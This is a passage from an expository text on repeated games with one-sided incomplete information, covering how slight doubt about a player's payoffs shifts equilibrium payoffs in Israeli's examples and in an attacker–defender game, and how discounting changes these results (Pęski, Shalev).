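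Israeli gives this example, with the informed player choosing the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0, −10 |

If both players know these payoffs, the informed player may get nothing. It plays Top forever because its opponent threatens to answer Bottom with Right. The opponent would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, but in equilibrium it never has to. The threat fails once the opponent suspects that the informed player may want to hurt it, since a player of that type would choose Bottom to provoke Right. The opponent therefore has to answer Bottom with Left, and the informed player is sure of getting 1.

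The same method helps the attacker in the two-target game. The type with payoffs opposite to the defender's is the even-handed attacker, who gains 1 from either target. To hold the true attacker to 3/4, the defender would have to guard A three-quarters of the time. But an even-handed attacker would then strike B and gain 3/4, when the defender could have held it to 1/2. The defender therefore needs a punishment that works against both types, and such a punishment is weaker against the true attacker.

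Israeli's formula gives the new minimum. The informed player commits to a mixed strategy, and the opponent chooses the response that hurts it most, among those that give the opponent at least its own maximin payoff. Suppose the attacker strikes A slightly less than half the time. Since B is then the likelier target, the defender can keep its expected loss to 1/2 only by guarding A at most half the time. Even at that limit, the attacker gets almost

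3 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1

No other strategy guarantees more, so doubt raises the attacker's lowest equilibrium payoff from 3/4 to 1. The table gives the range of payoffs when the attacker really prefers A.

| | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The defender is sure of the attacker's type | 3/4 to 3/2 | −1/2 to −1/4 |
| The defender has a slight doubt | 1 to 3/2 | −1/2 to −1/3 |

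In the equilibrium that is now best for the defender, the attacker always strikes A and the guard is at A in two rounds out of three, instead of three out of four. The attacker's minimum of 1 is less than the 3/2 it could earn by faking its payoffs to a defender who believes whatever it observes. But the attacker gets at least this minimum in every equilibrium with a defender who plans ahead, without having to act like the false type.

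Israeli does not explain how a player would create the doubt. If both players create doubts of this kind, the game may have no equilibrium. *Bayesian repeated games and reputation* (2015) also finds no equilibrium in some games about contributing to a public good, where each player privately knows its own payoffs. Those games can have equilibria if the players discount future payoffs.

### How patient each side is

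A one-in-a-million doubt can matter so much only because long-run averages give no weight to the early rounds. *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information* studies players who discount future payoffs. If the informed player is far more patient than its opponent, a small doubt can still abruptly change the informed player's possible payoffs. If both are equally patient, the folk theorem approximately holds again when the doubt is small, so a one-in-a-million doubt would no longer rule out payoffs close to 3/4 for the attacker.

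*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (Pęski, 2008) describes all the equilibrium payoffs when there are two types, the players are equally patient and care a great deal about the future, and the sets of possible payoffs are not too thin. There are usually more of these payoffs than Shalev's conditions allow, because the uninformed player needs to get its maximin payoff only on average, given its current belief, rather than against each type.

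Suppose the uninformed player can secure 0 and thinks both types are equally likely. It might accept −1 a round in the early rounds, which carry a tenth of the total weight, if it then gets 1 a round against the first type and 0 against the second. Its total is 0.8 against the first type and −0.1 against the second, an average of 0.35. Without discounting, the early losses would not affect its total, and the worse total would be 0. With discounting, the early losses lower its total, and it has already taken them when it learns which type it faces.

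Pęski also proves that equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in only a limited number of rounds can approximate every equilibrium payoff. *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014) extends this result to many games in which both sides have secrets.
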